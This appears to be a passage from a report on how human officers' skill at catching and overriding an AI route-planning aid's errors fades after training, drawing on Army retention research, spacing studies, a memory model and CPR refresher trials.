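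Complexity seems to reduce skill decay. This is compatible with the finding that cognitive demands increase decay, because a cognitive task can also be simple. Memorising nonsense syllables, for example, relies entirely on memory but has hardly any structure. Learners have to pay more attention to a complex task, and its parts may fit together in a way that makes them easier to remember. Wang found the greatest loss in tasks with moderate cognitive demands and minimal physical ones. Complex tasks showed modest losses whatever their other features, whereas losses in simple tasks depended heavily on those features.

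The kind of complexity may matter too. In Wang's data, people lost less skill on tasks with many distinct steps but more on tasks whose steps needed close ordering and timing (−0.45, against −0.29 for tasks that needed little of either). Tatel scored complexity from one to three and found that each extra point for the number of steps slowed the loss of accuracy by 0.03 standard deviations a month. But on mixed measures, skill also faded more slowly on tasks that needed close ordering and timing, which contradicts Wang's finding.

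It is also hard to separate complexity from realism. Real-world tasks in Tatel's data scored an average of 1.78 for the number of steps, compared with 1.10 for artificial laboratory tasks. People may remember real-world tasks better because they are complex, or because they are real and people care about doing them well. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the published version of the analysis, lists both only as possible influences on the rate of loss. Judging a route in a bridge report is both complex and real, while a short list of the aid's faults learned in a classroom is neither, so it doesn't matter much for the officer which explanation is right.

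### Practice beyond first mastery

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching a set standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a task without error, five more attempts are 50 percent overlearning. The extra practice could strengthen the memory, make the task more automatic and give the trainee confidence under stress.

Arthur and colleagues describe overlearning as apparently the most important influence on retention, but their data barely support that. Only 30 of their data points included information about overlearning, the amount of extra practice varied little among them, and skill loss varied little with that amount. An earlier meta-analysis of overlearning by Driskell and colleagues (1992) found a moderate benefit of 0.63 standard deviations. Wang had too little data to test the effect. Tatel tested whether the number of practice attempts changed the rate of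 loss, but the result was unclear.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers define mastery differently. Some require one error-free attempt, while others require two or three. Arthur and colleagues point out that people keep learning after their first perfect score, so overlearning may just be more learning. Tatel similarly argues that practice gradually makes a skill fast and effortless, and that overlearning may help because it brings trainees to that stage, which most never reach.

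Reliance training has so far hardly tried practice beyond first mastery. The Berlin students met only two failures in practice, too few to make catching errors automatic. A course could reasonably continue after an officer first catches every seeded error, and record how long she takes over each recommendation. If she is still getting faster without losing accuracy, she is still learning. No study has shown how many extra cases would delay a refresher, or by how long.

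People also differ in how much they retain after training. In one experiment that Arthur and colleagues describe, US Navy sailors took courses in basic electricity and electronics until they all reached the same standard. After 18 to 34 days without practice, the more able sailors remembered significantly more. In another experiment, people with earlier training in a subject retained more than newcomers, even though both groups had finished at the same level. An officer who planned convoys by hand for years before she got a decision aid may therefore keep her judgment longer than a recruit with the same end-of-course score.

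### Occasional use and familiar conditions

A little practice after the course seems to help a lot. Tatel found that accuracy fell 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly when people had occasional chances to use a skill, compared with an average loss of 0.08. The effect on mixed measures was the same size but not quite statistically significant, and there was no clear effect on speed.

These chances to practise included access to simulators and earlier retests of the same people, so some of the benefit may come from testing. That fits the misinformation experiments in which the effects of training lasted longer when researchers kept testing people, though the German employees who had taken the phishing test at six months did no better at twelve. The practice also involved using the skill itself, which Baker doesn't do when she accepts every route.

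The largest difference in the 1998 meta-analysis was between retest settings. The average change was −0.94 when people returned to the same place and followed the same procedure as in training, and −2.07 when something had changed. Only four data points involved a change, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. A difference is plausible because familiar surroundings contain cues that help people remember. If it is real, an officer who passes a retest in the classroom where she took the course may do worse at her own desk, where she needs the skill. Examiners would learn more by planting errors in the software she normally uses.

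### Learning procedures or learning the system

A course can teach officers a procedure for checking the aid's routes, or teach them how the aid works and let them reason about what to check. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (2000), compared these approaches in a simulated spacecraft life-support system, much like the one in the Berlin experiments. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within safe limits. When something failed, the operator had to notice, take manual control and deal with the fault while keeping up with secondary tasks.

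The researchers trained 25 people extensively. One group learned precise procedures to follow after a fault, and the other learned how the parts of the system affect one another. Everyone then took a one-hour test with practised faults, new faults and emergencies. Eight months later, 17 of them took another test, with no practice in between.

Sauer and colleagues compared people trained in procedures with people trained to understand the system more deeply. The type of training had little effect on how well people controlled the system, although it changed how they managed and understood it. Neither group showed the general decline that the researchers had expected after eight months. The researchers had also expected the group trained in procedures to lose more over that time, and to do better than the other group on familiar faults but worse on new ones.

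This is encouraging, because supervising an automated system is much more like overriding an aid than juggling or CPR is. It is also a complex task, so the result fits the idea that complexity protects skills. But only 17 people took part. On Tatel's line, accuracy falls by about 0.9 standard deviations in eight months. An experiment this small would probably have detected that loss, but could easily have missed one half as large. The operators had also trained extensively, while most reliance courses last a few hours at most. In addition, the long test session gave them time to relearn.

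The one sign of strain was that, when faults were complex, people at the second test concentrated more on the main task of controlling the system, at the expense of their other tasks. Sauer and colleagues expect people under pressure to protect their most important goal by putting in more effort or neglecting something else, so main-task scores can stay high while the skill becomes harder to use. A convoy officer's main task is to get the trucks moving, so she could easily neglect checking the aid's advice, and nobody would notice until the aid recommended a bad route.

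The experiment doesn't settle whether a reliance course should teach procedures or understanding. The earlier studies that Sauer and colleagues review also have mixed results. In some, operators who had learned procedures handled even new faults as well as those who had learned principles. In another, people who had learned rules for diagnosing faults did worse on new ones than people who had been told how the system worked. Understanding might be more useful after a software update, when the old procedure may check for the wrong fault.

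### Which part of override skill fades first

The table applies these features to the four parts of override skill. The ratings are judgments, not measurements.

| Part | Reasons to expect fast loss | Reasons to expect slow loss | Likely order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking routine | Fixed sequence, few steps, easy to skip when busy | Can become a habit if the officer does it every day | First |
| Knowledge of where the aid fails | Purely cognitive, simple, seldom needed | Easy to rehearse mentally | Second |
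| Judging the evidence | Cognitive, depends on accuracy, seldom corrected | Complex, open-loop, builds on knowledge of the job | Third |
| Override threshold | Can shift quickly with experience of the aid | Can stay put if experience does not change | Not ranked |

The features alone don't determine whether the checking routine or the knowledge of where the aid fails should rank first, because both are simple and most of the evidence suggests that simple skills fade quickly. The routine ranks first mainly because of evidence from more closely comparable cases. Six of the eleven Berlin students who followed the final false diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, even though they had finished training only hours earlier. Over a year, the Ugandan pupils kept most of their ability to judge claims but became less inclined to check whether a claim was based on research. In both cases,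 people may have remembered how to check but not done it, which would have the same result for the officer's convoy as forgetting how.

The predictors conflict most on judging the evidence. Its cognitive demands and dependence on accuracy suggest fast loss, but its complexity and realism suggest slow loss. The delayed tests of similar judgments don't resolve the conflict, since the German employees lost their gain much faster than the Ugandan pupils did. Judgment comes third partly because an officer's ordinary work can maintain it. If judgment is a perceptual skill, the predictors may not apply.

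People don't forget the override threshold, so it isn't included in the order of decay. With a reliable aid, it could rise before any of the other parts has faded.

The order also depends on how an officer spends the months after the course. It fits Baker best, since she never checks the aid's advice. Adams works without the aid, so she has no advice to check and no reason to think about its faults. Either of those parts could decline first, but she still reads bridge reports. The order is probably wrong for Clark. Her daily checks should keep the routine fresh, but she gets no feedback on bad routes, so her judgment may decline first.

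Despite this uncertainty, the parts are worth testing separately, because an officer needs all of them to catch an error. Suppose that at the end of the course she recognises 95 percent of the situations in which the aid may fail, opens the bridge report in 95 percent of the situations she recognises, and correctly judges 89 percent of the reports she opens. If she accepts every route that she doesn't check, she catches about 16 bad routes out of 20. If she later opens the report only 75 percent of the time, she catches about 13, even though she has forgotten nothing about the aid and reads bridge reports as well as before.

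## The US Army's method for predicting forgetting, applied to overrides

The US Army's User's Decision Aid (UDA), published in 1985, turns such features into a forecast. A trainer answers ten questions about a task, and the total score predicts what share of a unit could still do the task after a given time without practice. Despite its name, the UDA does not involve AI, and trainers could fill it in on paper. For the convoy officer's decision to accept or override a route, it predicts that only one officer in ten could still do it properly after eight weeks. A force relying on this forecast would hold refreshers every few weeks, but the predicted share more than triples if a trainer changes one answer, and infantry captains lost far less skill on a digital command system over the same length of time.

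### Ten questions and a total

*User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) sets out the questions. A trainer who knows the task picks one answer to each, and each answer is worth a fixed number of points. The table gives shortened versions of the questions. Its last column, which is not from the manual, scores the convoy officer's decision as an illustration, assuming that she has no checklist.

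| Question | Points for each answer | Override decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a job or memory aid? | yes 1, no 0 | 0 |
| 2. How good is it? | excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 | skipped |
| 3. How many steps? | one 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more 0 | 25 |
| 4. Do the steps have a set order? | none 10, all 5, some 0 | skipped |
| 5. Can you tell from the task whether you are doing it right? | at all steps 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 | skipped |
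| 6. Is there a time limit? | no 40, an easy one 35, a hard one 0 | 35 |
| 7. How much thinking does it take? | almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 | 3 |
| 8. How many facts must people memorise? | none 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more 0 | 13 |
| 9. How hard are the facts? | none to remember 34, simple 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 | 12 |
| 10. How much motor skill does it take? | none 2, a little 0, considerable 16, very great 3 | 2 |
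| Total | | 90 |

The higher the total, the longer soldiers should remember the task. The trainer looks the total up in a printed table, which gives percentages for every week up to 26 and every month up to 12. A total of 140, for example, means that 36 percent of the unit could still do the task after 16 weeks. Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues (1985), in *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills*, give the rule behind the table:

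share still able (%) = 100 × ((total − 80) / 100)^(weeks / 8)

At eight weeks the exponent is 1, so the forecast is the total minus 80, as a percentage. Each further eight weeks multiplies the forecast by the same fraction, so the curve has a constant half-life. With a total of 90, the forecast is that 56 percent of officers will still have the skill after two weeks, 32 percent after four, 10 percent after eight and 1 percent after 16. Half of them would have lost it within 17 days.

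Most of the answers in the last column follow from the manual's definitions. Identifying a tank counts as one step, however many features a soldier has to weigh, because nobody can observe those smaller decisions. Judging a route is one step for the same reason. The manual defines thinking as complex if it involves choosing based on subtle clues, and gives telling types of vehicle apart as an example. The officer might have to remember four to eight facts, such as when the aid's road data lag and what her trucks weigh when loaded.

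Other trainers could reasonably answer differently. One might rate the task as simple thinking, which includes rough comparisons of weight and easy sums, because that is all the officer needs when a truck is obviously too heavy for a bridge. That answer raises the total to 115 and the eight-week forecast to 35 percent. Another trainer might instead count opening the report, finding the bridge and comparing the weights as separate steps, and would then have to answer whether people can tell that they are doing the task right. They can't, because the screen looks the same whether the officer has accepted a good route or a bad one. With the steps in a fixed order, the total falls to 84 and the forecast to 4 percent.

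The time limit matters even more. If officers often fail because they run out of time, the total drops to 55, and the rule gives a share below zero. An officer who had to approve plans as fast as the tools in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment produced them would face such a limit.

### Where the points came from

The points come from what soldiers could still do two months after training. In one experiment, the Army's researchers trained 165 infantry soldiers on 18 tasks until each had done every task without error, then retested a third of them after two months. Those soldiers remembered some physical tasks well, but none could correctly name vehicles, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones.

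Telling friend from foe is the task in the Army's data most like judging an aid's advice, so this result seems to support the bleak forecast for overrides. The support isn't independent, because the researchers used the infantry results to set the UDA's points. Complex thinking probably gets only 3 points because soldiers did so badly on tasks like this one. The infantrymen may also have had little reason to practise naming vehicles between the tests, whereas an officer who plans convoys reads bridge reports as part of her job.

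Rose and colleagues combined the infantry results with those of 135 soldiers who had finished basic training about two months earlier, which gave them 54 tasks. For each possible answer to a question, they averaged the share of soldiers who could still do the tasks given that answer. They then used regression to set the weight of each question. The resulting scores accounted for 79 percent of the variation between tasks.

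That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers tested the points on the same tasks they had used to set them. With 29 possible answers and only 54 tasks, the points for some answers were based on very few tasks. None of the tasks had an excellent job aid or called for very complex thinking, so the researchers had to choose the points for those answers themselves.

### The artillery test

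A better test came from artillery crews at Fort Ord, California. About 140 soldiers learned 22 tasks, such as setting fuzes and dismantling a machine gun, and researchers retested groups of them about every two months.

| Time since training | Soldiers tested | Average forecast | Average result | Correlation across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 months | 60 | 71% | 75% | 0.91 |
| About 4 months | 90 | 53% | 60% | 0.61 |
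| About 6 months | 114 | 41% | 79% | 0.71 |

The UDA was good at predicting which tasks soldiers would find hardest to retain, but worse at predicting how many would pass. Its forecast for a task was off by an average of nine percentage points at two months and 19 points at four. Soldiers did better at six months than at two because many had been practising. Depending on the period, about 45 to 70 percent reported individual training on the tasks since the last test. The experiment therefore can't confirm how fast people forget a task they never practise.

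Some of the agreement at two months also comes from fitting the UDA to the artillery tasks it was tested on. Rose and colleagues had tried several dozen rules for turning totals into percentages and kept the one that best fitted the first two artillery retests. They also added the question about time limits after finding that the UDA predicted too little forgetting on timed artillery tasks, and they used the artillery tasks when they recalculated the points. They nevertheless call it a true test, on the grounds that the artillery tasks had played no part in developing the UDA.

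None of the artillery tasks scored as low as an override. The lowest forecast at two months was 32 percent, which corresponds to a total of 112. The UDA may underestimate performance on tasks at the bottom of its scale. For the five tasks with the lowest totals, it predicted an average of 20 percent at four months, but the soldiers' actual average was 39 percent. Their practice between tests may explain the difference.

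A force could also predict retention from how people do on their first attempt. The share of soldiers who got an artillery task right before the researchers trained them correlated with the later results at 0.80, 0.64 and 0.75, about as well as the UDA did. Rose and colleagues still preferred the UDA because units can use it without testing soldiers. But a force that measures decay properly will already have officers' scores from before the course, and those scores don't depend on points derived from soldiers' tasks in the 1980s.

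### An Australian critique

Stothard and Nicholson (2001), in *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, reviewed the UDA for Australia's defence science organisation. They considered it the only usable method of predicting retention and liked its simple questionnaire. But they judged it unreliable because nobody had properly validated its forgetting curves and it ignores how well people originally learned the task.

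The artillery test supports their criticism of the curves, but their criticism about training is harder to assess. It seems serious for reliance training, because the method would give the same forecast for an officer who has only heard a warning as for one who has practised with a failing aid. However, the artillery soldiers did half of their tasks twice more after getting them right, and this made no consistent difference to what they retained. Two repetitions are much less than thorough training, so the result is weak evidence about whether a much longer course would delay forgetting.

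Like the earlier reviews, Stothard and Nicholson favour a forgetting curve that drops more steeply at first than the UDA's half-life curve and then levels off more. If they are right, a half-life curve that fits the results at two months will predict too much forgetting later. The artillery results did exceed the forecasts by a growing margin, but practice would have had the same effect.

They give 45 percent as the UDA's forecast after two weeks for a task with a total of 120. This figure is best ignored, because the rule gives 80 percent at two weeks and reaches 45 percent only at seven weeks. They may have read the wrong column.

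### What a forecast of 10 percent would mean

A forecast of 10 percent means that one officer in ten would meet whatever standard the examiner sets, not that an officer would catch one bad route in ten. When the artillery soldiers had to select ammunition at the four-month test, they got more than two-thirds of the steps right, but only 9 percent got every step right. Similarly, an officer who catches 15 bad routes out of 20 instead of 16 has lost very little skill, but she fails if the pass mark is 16. Most officers could therefore fail a strict test after eight weeks even if their average d′ had hardly fallen. The UDA's forecast also does not reflect needless overrides unless the examiner includes them in the standard.

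In the manual, Rose and colleagues tell trainers to rate a task as soldiers would do it in a test, not in an operation. This makes the UDA a poor guide to the checking routine. Suppose a trainer rates only the routine of opening the bridge report, finding the bridge and comparing its limit with the heaviest truck. The routine has a few ordered steps, a simple comparison and one to three simple facts. With an easy time limit, the total is 133, and the forecast is 53 percent at eight weeks, against 10 percent for judging the route. The UDA therefore predicts that soldiers will retain the routine longer than the judgment. Research on people who skip their checks suggests the opposite order, but both could be right, because that order reflects what people bother to do at work as well as what they remember.

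The same problem may have affected the artillery tests. Soldiers often left out steps such as repeating a command aloud, and Rose and colleagues suspected that the soldiers considered these steps unnecessary. Checking the bridge report can also seem unnecessary after a month of good routes.

### Measured retention on a digital command system

Using command software resembles supervising an AI aid more than setting a fuze does. Goodwin, Leibrecht and colleagues studied one such system, FBCB2, in *Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operating Skills among Infantry Captains Career Course Students* (2007). FBCB2 shows commanders where units are and carries messages and reports between them. The researchers tested 54 infantry captains at the end of a two-day course and again eight weeks later. None had used FBCB2 in the meantime.

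The captains completed 72 percent of 13 practical tasks without error at the end of the course and 62 percent eight weeks later. Their scores on a written test fell only from 40 to 38 percent. The practical tasks also took them longer, 35 minutes instead of 28. Even so, the UDA would forecast a loss this small only for a task with a total of about 166, far above the 90 for an override.

However, nearly three-quarters of the captains had already used FBCB2 in combat, and they were not tested before the course, so it is unclear how much of their skill came from the course. The six captains who had never used the system did worse throughout, and they were the only group whose scores on the individual parts of the tasks fell significantly. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but officers taking their first course on a new AI aid are more like these six than like the captains with combat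 experience of the system.

The captains also forgot some facts completely, which the overall averages don't show. At the end of the course, 69 percent picked the right size limit for one type of message from four options. Eight weeks later, only 24 percent did, about what guessing would produce. An officer could forget an isolated fact about her aid in the same way, such as that its road data lag by one week rather than two.

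Other Army research on digital skills gives mixed results. Goodwin and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanders (1999) on an earlier system for tanks. After 30 days without training, 52 percent fewer soldiers met the standard for drawing and sending map overlays, and 23 percent fewer met it for sending reports. By contrast, Schaab and Moses (2001) found 21 military intelligence personnel 90 percent proficient two months after training on an intelligence system. They tested different people at each interval, and the only two tested at one year scored 78 percent.

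Much of the gap between the tank crews and the captains probably comes from how forgetting was measured. Sanders counted how many of the soldiers who initially met the standard still met it later. Some of them must have passed the first time partly by luck, and would tend to do worse on a second test even if they had forgotten nothing. When he used everyone's average scores instead, he found no significant loss on the message tasks. The tank soldiers also had much less experience with computers.

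Training, experience and written test scores together explained only 25 to 32 percent of the variation in most of the captains' practical scores. The best single predictor was general experience with computers, while hours of FBCB2 training and months of using it in combat predicted almost nothing. A commander will therefore learn little from service records about which officers need a refresher, and will have to test them. The UDA can't identify these officers either, because it forecasts results only for whole units.

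Tasks with more steps had lower scores, as the UDA would predict, but the correlations of −0.28 to −0.42 were not significant. This surprised Goodwin and colleagues, because earlier work had linked complexity to the loss of digital skills. The result is weak evidence against counting steps, because with only 13 tasks a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant.

One kind of mistake in the experiment closely resembles a missed override. When the captains searched the address book, FBCB2 sometimes returned a near match, such as the deputy commander instead of the commander. Anyone who accepted the result without checking sent the message to the wrong person. On one messaging task, eight of the 54 captains failed at the second test, and all eight had made this mistake. Forgetting does not seem to be the cause, because 85 percent of the captains had the right address at both tests.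 Some captains had probably never learned to check, and a refresher can't restore a habit that the original course did not teach.

### Checklists in place of memory

An officer does not need to remember steps she can read from a checklist. The Army's researchers came across this effect by accident in the first year of their project, when they tested vehicle mechanics on six tasks and retested them about two months later. The mechanics were slower on the retest but averaged less than one error per task. Rose and colleagues explained that the mechanics only had to follow the instructions in their technical manuals. The researchers learned little about forgetting from this, so the next year they chose tasks that soldiers do from memory.

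The UDA can estimate how a checklist might affect how well people retain the skill of overriding. The table again uses invented ratings of the convoy officer's decision, with the time limit rated easy and the thinking rated complex in every case.

| Checklist | What she must still remember | Total | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Four to eight somewhat hard facts | 90 | 10% | 1% |
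| Marginally good | The same facts | 93 | 13% | 2% |
| Very good | One to three simple facts | 140 | 60% | 36% |
| Excellent | Nothing | 151 | 71% | 50% |

A checklist that only says "check the bridges" would hardly help, but if the forecasts are right, adding the AI aid's known faults and where to find the latest report would make a very large difference. The figures for the excellent checklist are the least certain, because the researchers chose its points without having seen any task with a job aid that good.

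Few checklists for overrides could be rated excellent anyway, because an excellent aid lets someone do the whole task correctly with no other information or help. An officer following a checklist can compare the heaviest truck with the stated limit, but she has to decide for herself what to do when the report is two days old and the truck is just under the limit. The manual warns that job aids help less with higher thought processes than with memorised facts or fixed procedures. If someone could write down a complete set of rules for spotting bad routes, the developer could probably build them into the software, leaving the officer to catch whatever errors the rules missed.

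A checklist also works only if people open it. One of the artillery tasks was to turn to the right page of the manual before servicing the howitzer's breech, and at the first test only 21 percent of the soldiers did so. The researchers noticed that it was nearly impossible to keep the manual open at a readable angle while using both hands on the heavy breech. An officer with 40 routes to review each week might also give up on a separate document, so the list should be on the screen where she approves them.

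Help that people have to look for may reach them too late. Half of the captains in the FBCB2 experiment used the system's help function during the second test, and they got 66 percent of the practical test right, compared with 79 percent for the rest. The help function probably did not cause the difference, since captains who were already lost had more reason to use it, but it did not bring them up to the level of the others. It also could not help the captains who messaged the wrong person, because they did not know they had made a mistake.

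A checklist is clearly better than memory after a software update, because the unit can send out a corrected list as soon as someone has identified the new model's faults.

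## How the spacing of refreshers affects retention

Experiments on memory for facts show that the best gap between two study sessions grows with the time people need to remember the material, and is about a month for facts that must last a year. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on overriding an AI aid. An officer can look up facts about the aid in a checklist, but deciding what to do when the bridge report is two days old takes judgment, which only practice can maintain. What she does in a refresher may matter as much as when she takes it.

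### Spacing and extra practice

People remember more when they spread a fixed amount of practice over several sessions than when they do it all at once. Psychologists call this the spacing effect. The effect is separate from the benefit of extra practice, though a refresher usually provides both. Suppose one officer practises for two hours in an afternoon, while another practises for one hour now and one hour next month. If the second officer does better on a test some months after her last session, spacing is a likely reason. But if she had practised for two hours now and a third hour next month, the extra hour could explain her better result.

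Spacing improves recall of verbal material very consistently. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, pooled 271 comparisons between groups with equal study time. People recalled 47 percent of the material after studying it in separate episodes and 37 percent after studying it without a break. Spacing failed to help in only 12 of the comparisons.

That result shows that some gap is better than none, but not how long the gap should be. Most of the experiments tested people within a day, and some of the best-known ones with longer delays made people relearn everything perfectly at each session. People who had waited longer between sessions had forgotten more, so they needed more practice to get back to a perfect score. Their better results later could have come from the extra practice rather than the gap. A fair comparison has to fix the number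 of practice attempts in the later sessions.

### How the best gap depends on the delay

Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, made this comparison over much longer periods. They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). Participants practised until they had answered each question correctly once. After a gap of three minutes to 105 days, they answered every question twice more and saw the correct answer each time. They took a final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after that second session.

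For each delay, scores rose as the gap grew, peaked and then fell. The researchers fitted curves to the results to estimate where each peak lay.

| Delay before the final test | Best gap for recall | Best gap as a share of the delay | Best gap for multiple choice | Gain in recall over a three-minute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 1.6 days | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 7 days | 59% |
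| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 10 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 25 days | 77% |

The best gap between sessions gets longer as the delay before the test grows, but becomes a smaller fraction of it, so a rule such as "wait a fifth of the time you need to remember it" would be wrong for long delays. The exact figures are less certain than this pattern, because only 25 to 45 people completed each version of the 350-day test, and the nearest gaps tested to the estimated best gap of 27 days were 21 and 35 days.

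It is safer to schedule a refresher too late than too early, because scores rose steeply as the gap approached its best length and declined slowly beyond it. An organisation that runs its whole course in one week without a later refresher makes the worse mistake, and it may not notice, because compressed practice produces high scores at the end of the week.

These results apply most directly to the facts an officer has to remember, such as the week's lag in the aid's road data after a flood, but it is less clear whether they apply to judging a route. Cepeda and colleagues' 2006 review covers only the recall of verbal material, but it describes earlier reviews that included other skills. In Moss (1996), over 80 percent of studies on verbal information and on motor skills found a benefit from longer gaps. Only a third of the studies on intellectual skills, such as doing calculations, found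 a benefit, and half found no effect. In Donovan and Radosevich (1999), longer gaps brought smaller benefits for skills such as typing and gymnastics. Cepeda and colleagues criticise that review for leaving out at least 55 relevant articles, so its results may not be reliable. Even so, the best gap for convoy planning may not be 27 days.

Another limitation for a commander is that the experiment shows which gap gives the best score on a single date, while an officer could receive a bad route on any day. With a gap of 27 days, people may forget a good deal before the second session. That does no harm if only the final test counts, but it could matter to an officer who uses the aid throughout those 27 days.

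### The Predictive Performance Equation

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed a model that forecasts how well a person will remember something after any schedule of practice. Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*, introduced it as the Predictive Performance Equation (PPE) and built it from parts of earlier memory models. Collins, Sense and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Predictive Accuracy of Models of Learning and Retention*, set it out in five equations:

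M = N^0.1 × T^(−k)

T = Σ wᵢtᵢ

wᵢ = tᵢ^(−x) / Σ tⱼ^(−x)

k = b + m × average of [1 / ln(gapⱼ + e)]

P = 1 / (1 + e^((τ − M) / s))

M is the strength of the memory, and P is the probability of a correct answer. N is the number of times the person has practised. Collins and colleagues hold its exponent constant at 0.1, so each further session adds less than the one before. The time since session i is tᵢ, and T is a weighted average of these times. The weights wᵢ give recent sessions more influence, and the exponent x controls how much more.

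The decay rate, k, depends on each gap between sessions, gapⱼ, and on two numbers fitted to the person's results, b and m. The lowest possible decay rate is b, and m is how much closely packed practice can add to it. (Collins and colleagues write the decay rate as d, but here d already stands for an effect size.) The constant e is about 2.718. The memory strength at which the person has an even chance of being right is τ, and s controls how sharply the probability changes around that point.

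The spacing effect comes from the fraction 1/ln(gap + e), which equals 1 when there is no gap and shrinks as the gap grows. Sessions held back to back therefore give the fastest decay, b + m, while very wide gaps bring the rate down towards b. But wide gaps also have a drawback in the model, because they make the earlier sessions older and so increase T.

Suppose one officer practises on three consecutive days and another practises three times, 30 days apart. The table uses invented values of x = 0.6, b = 0.05, m = 0.25, τ = 0.5 and s = 0.15, with time in days. For daily practice, the fraction is 0.76 and the decay rate is 0.240. For monthly practice, the fraction is 0.29 and the decay rate is 0.122, about half as high.

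| Days since the last session | Correct after daily practice | Correct after monthly practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% |
| 30 | 48% | 78% |
| 90 | 31% | 70% |
| 180 | 23% | 63% |

On the day after the last session, the officer who practised daily is slightly ahead, so a trainer who tests only then would choose daily practice, even though it does far worse after a month. At 180 days, T is 181 for daily practice and about 208 for monthly practice, so the monthly officer's practice is older on average. But her memory decays more slowly, and its strength is 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the officer who practised daily.

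The example shows how the model works, but a unit can't use it to choose a gap. With the same invented values, gaps of a year would give an even better forecast at 180 days, 72 percent, but people don't seem to keep improving as gaps get longer. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Cepeda and colleagues describe, 150 people took a test six months after their second session. They did best with a gap of one month between sessions and slightly worse with longer gaps. The model's best gap also depends on its parameter values, so a unit would have to fit the model to its own officers' results before using it to choose a gap.

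Fitting the model takes a fair amount of data. Collins and colleagues had 61 people learn Japanese words in three sessions over three weeks and used the earlier sessions to predict the later ones. The model predicted better when it used a person's results on all 30 words than when it treated each word separately. Its predicted average scores for the second session were off by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the schedule, compared with 11 to 25 points when it treated words separately. An officer who has judged only a handful of bad routes would provide much less data.

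*Extending the Predictive Performance Equation to Account for Multivariate Performance* (Collins et al., 2022) compared the PPE with a rival model by Pavlik and Anderson. Thirty-eight people learned pairs of drawings and numbers on 17 different schedules and were tested 12 and 36 hours later. The PPE predicted accuracy better for 81 percent of them. This supports the model for retention over a day and a half, but a refresher schedule has to work over months.

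*Parameter correlations in the predictive performance equation* also points out that the fitted parameters can be correlated, which makes it difficult to tell why a person's performance changes. A trainer therefore shouldn't read a high value of b as proof that an officer forgets quickly. And the PPE predicts the chance of a correct answer, not d′ or c.

### Schedules with more than one refresher

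An officer who keeps using an aid for years will need several refreshers, and the evidence on how to space them is less settled. *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets* (Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues, 2022) states that gaps that grow from one session to the next produce better long-term retention than equal gaps. But Küpper-Tetzel, Kapler and Wiseheart (2014) found that research had not reached a conclusive answer even for three sessions. Memory models also disagree, and Pavlik and Anderson's predicts that shrinking gaps work best. A unit therefore has no firm reason to prefer a complicated schedule to equal gaps.

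There is better evidence that later sessions can be short. Kumar and colleagues analysed the scores of 39,157 people who played two attention games on the Lumosity website over five years, with breaks of a few days to more than two years. Players' first score was about 20 percent lower after 100 days away and about 50 percent lower after 400 days, but they recovered within a few games. The researchers attribute much of the drop to a loss of readiness, which includes familiarity with the controls and the right focus of attention, rather than to a loss of skill.

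An officer returning to an aid might also need a few routes to readjust. A short refresher would then be worthwhile even if she had forgotten little, because she could make her first mistakes in an exercise. The comparison with Lumosity players is loose, though, because they chose when to take breaks, so people who came back after a year may differ from those who never came back, and because the games gave them a score every time.

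### Refresher intervals in resuscitation

Some of the best evidence on refresher intervals at work comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), because many people need the skill and few use it often. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health-care providers to practise every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. After a year, they measured how many performed excellent CPR, defined as meeting strict targets for the depth, rate and release of chest compressions.

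| Time between sessions | People tested after a year | Performed excellent CPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26 | 58% |
| 3 months | 46 | 26% |
| 6 months | 47 | 21% |
| 12 months | 48 | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly better than the other three schedules. The differences among those three could easily be due to chance, so the trial gives little reason to choose practice every three months over every six.

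People who practised every month had about three times as many sessions as those who practised every three months, and they had practised much more recently when they took the final test. Their advantage is therefore not purely an effect of spacing. The trial shows what a hospital gets by paying for more sessions, but not how best to space a fixed number of them.

Dropout may also have exaggerated the monthly group's advantage. Far fewer people in that group reached the final test, and those who kept up the demanding schedule may have been more motivated or more skilled. Commanders could see similar dropout, because officers who have little time for one refresher a year may not attend twelve.

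The trial is encouraging about short, regular practice, but CPR differs from overriding an aid in ways that matter for the interval. The target for chest compressions hardly changes from one patient to the next. *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the guidelines as 5 to 6 centimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute. A manikin with sensors can show trainees at once whether they have met the guidelines, so they get feedback on more than 200 compressions in two minutes. The convoy officer has to judge a different route each time, and a two-minute refresher would barely give her time to read one bridge report. In the earlier example, she learned the truth about a wrong route only every three weeks.

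Instant feedback can also make a trainee look more skilled than she is. Dong and colleagues watched eight novices do two minutes of chest compressions, with a feedback display on for the first minute and off for the second. The novices felt unsure once the display was off. One of the six instructors interviewed said that beginners keep a good rhythm with a metronome but quickly drift without it. An exercise that highlights every bad route as soon as the officer reaches it could have the same effect, because she would learn to respond to highlighting that her real software doesn't have. She should therefore judge the route before she sees the answer.

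### Personalised schedules

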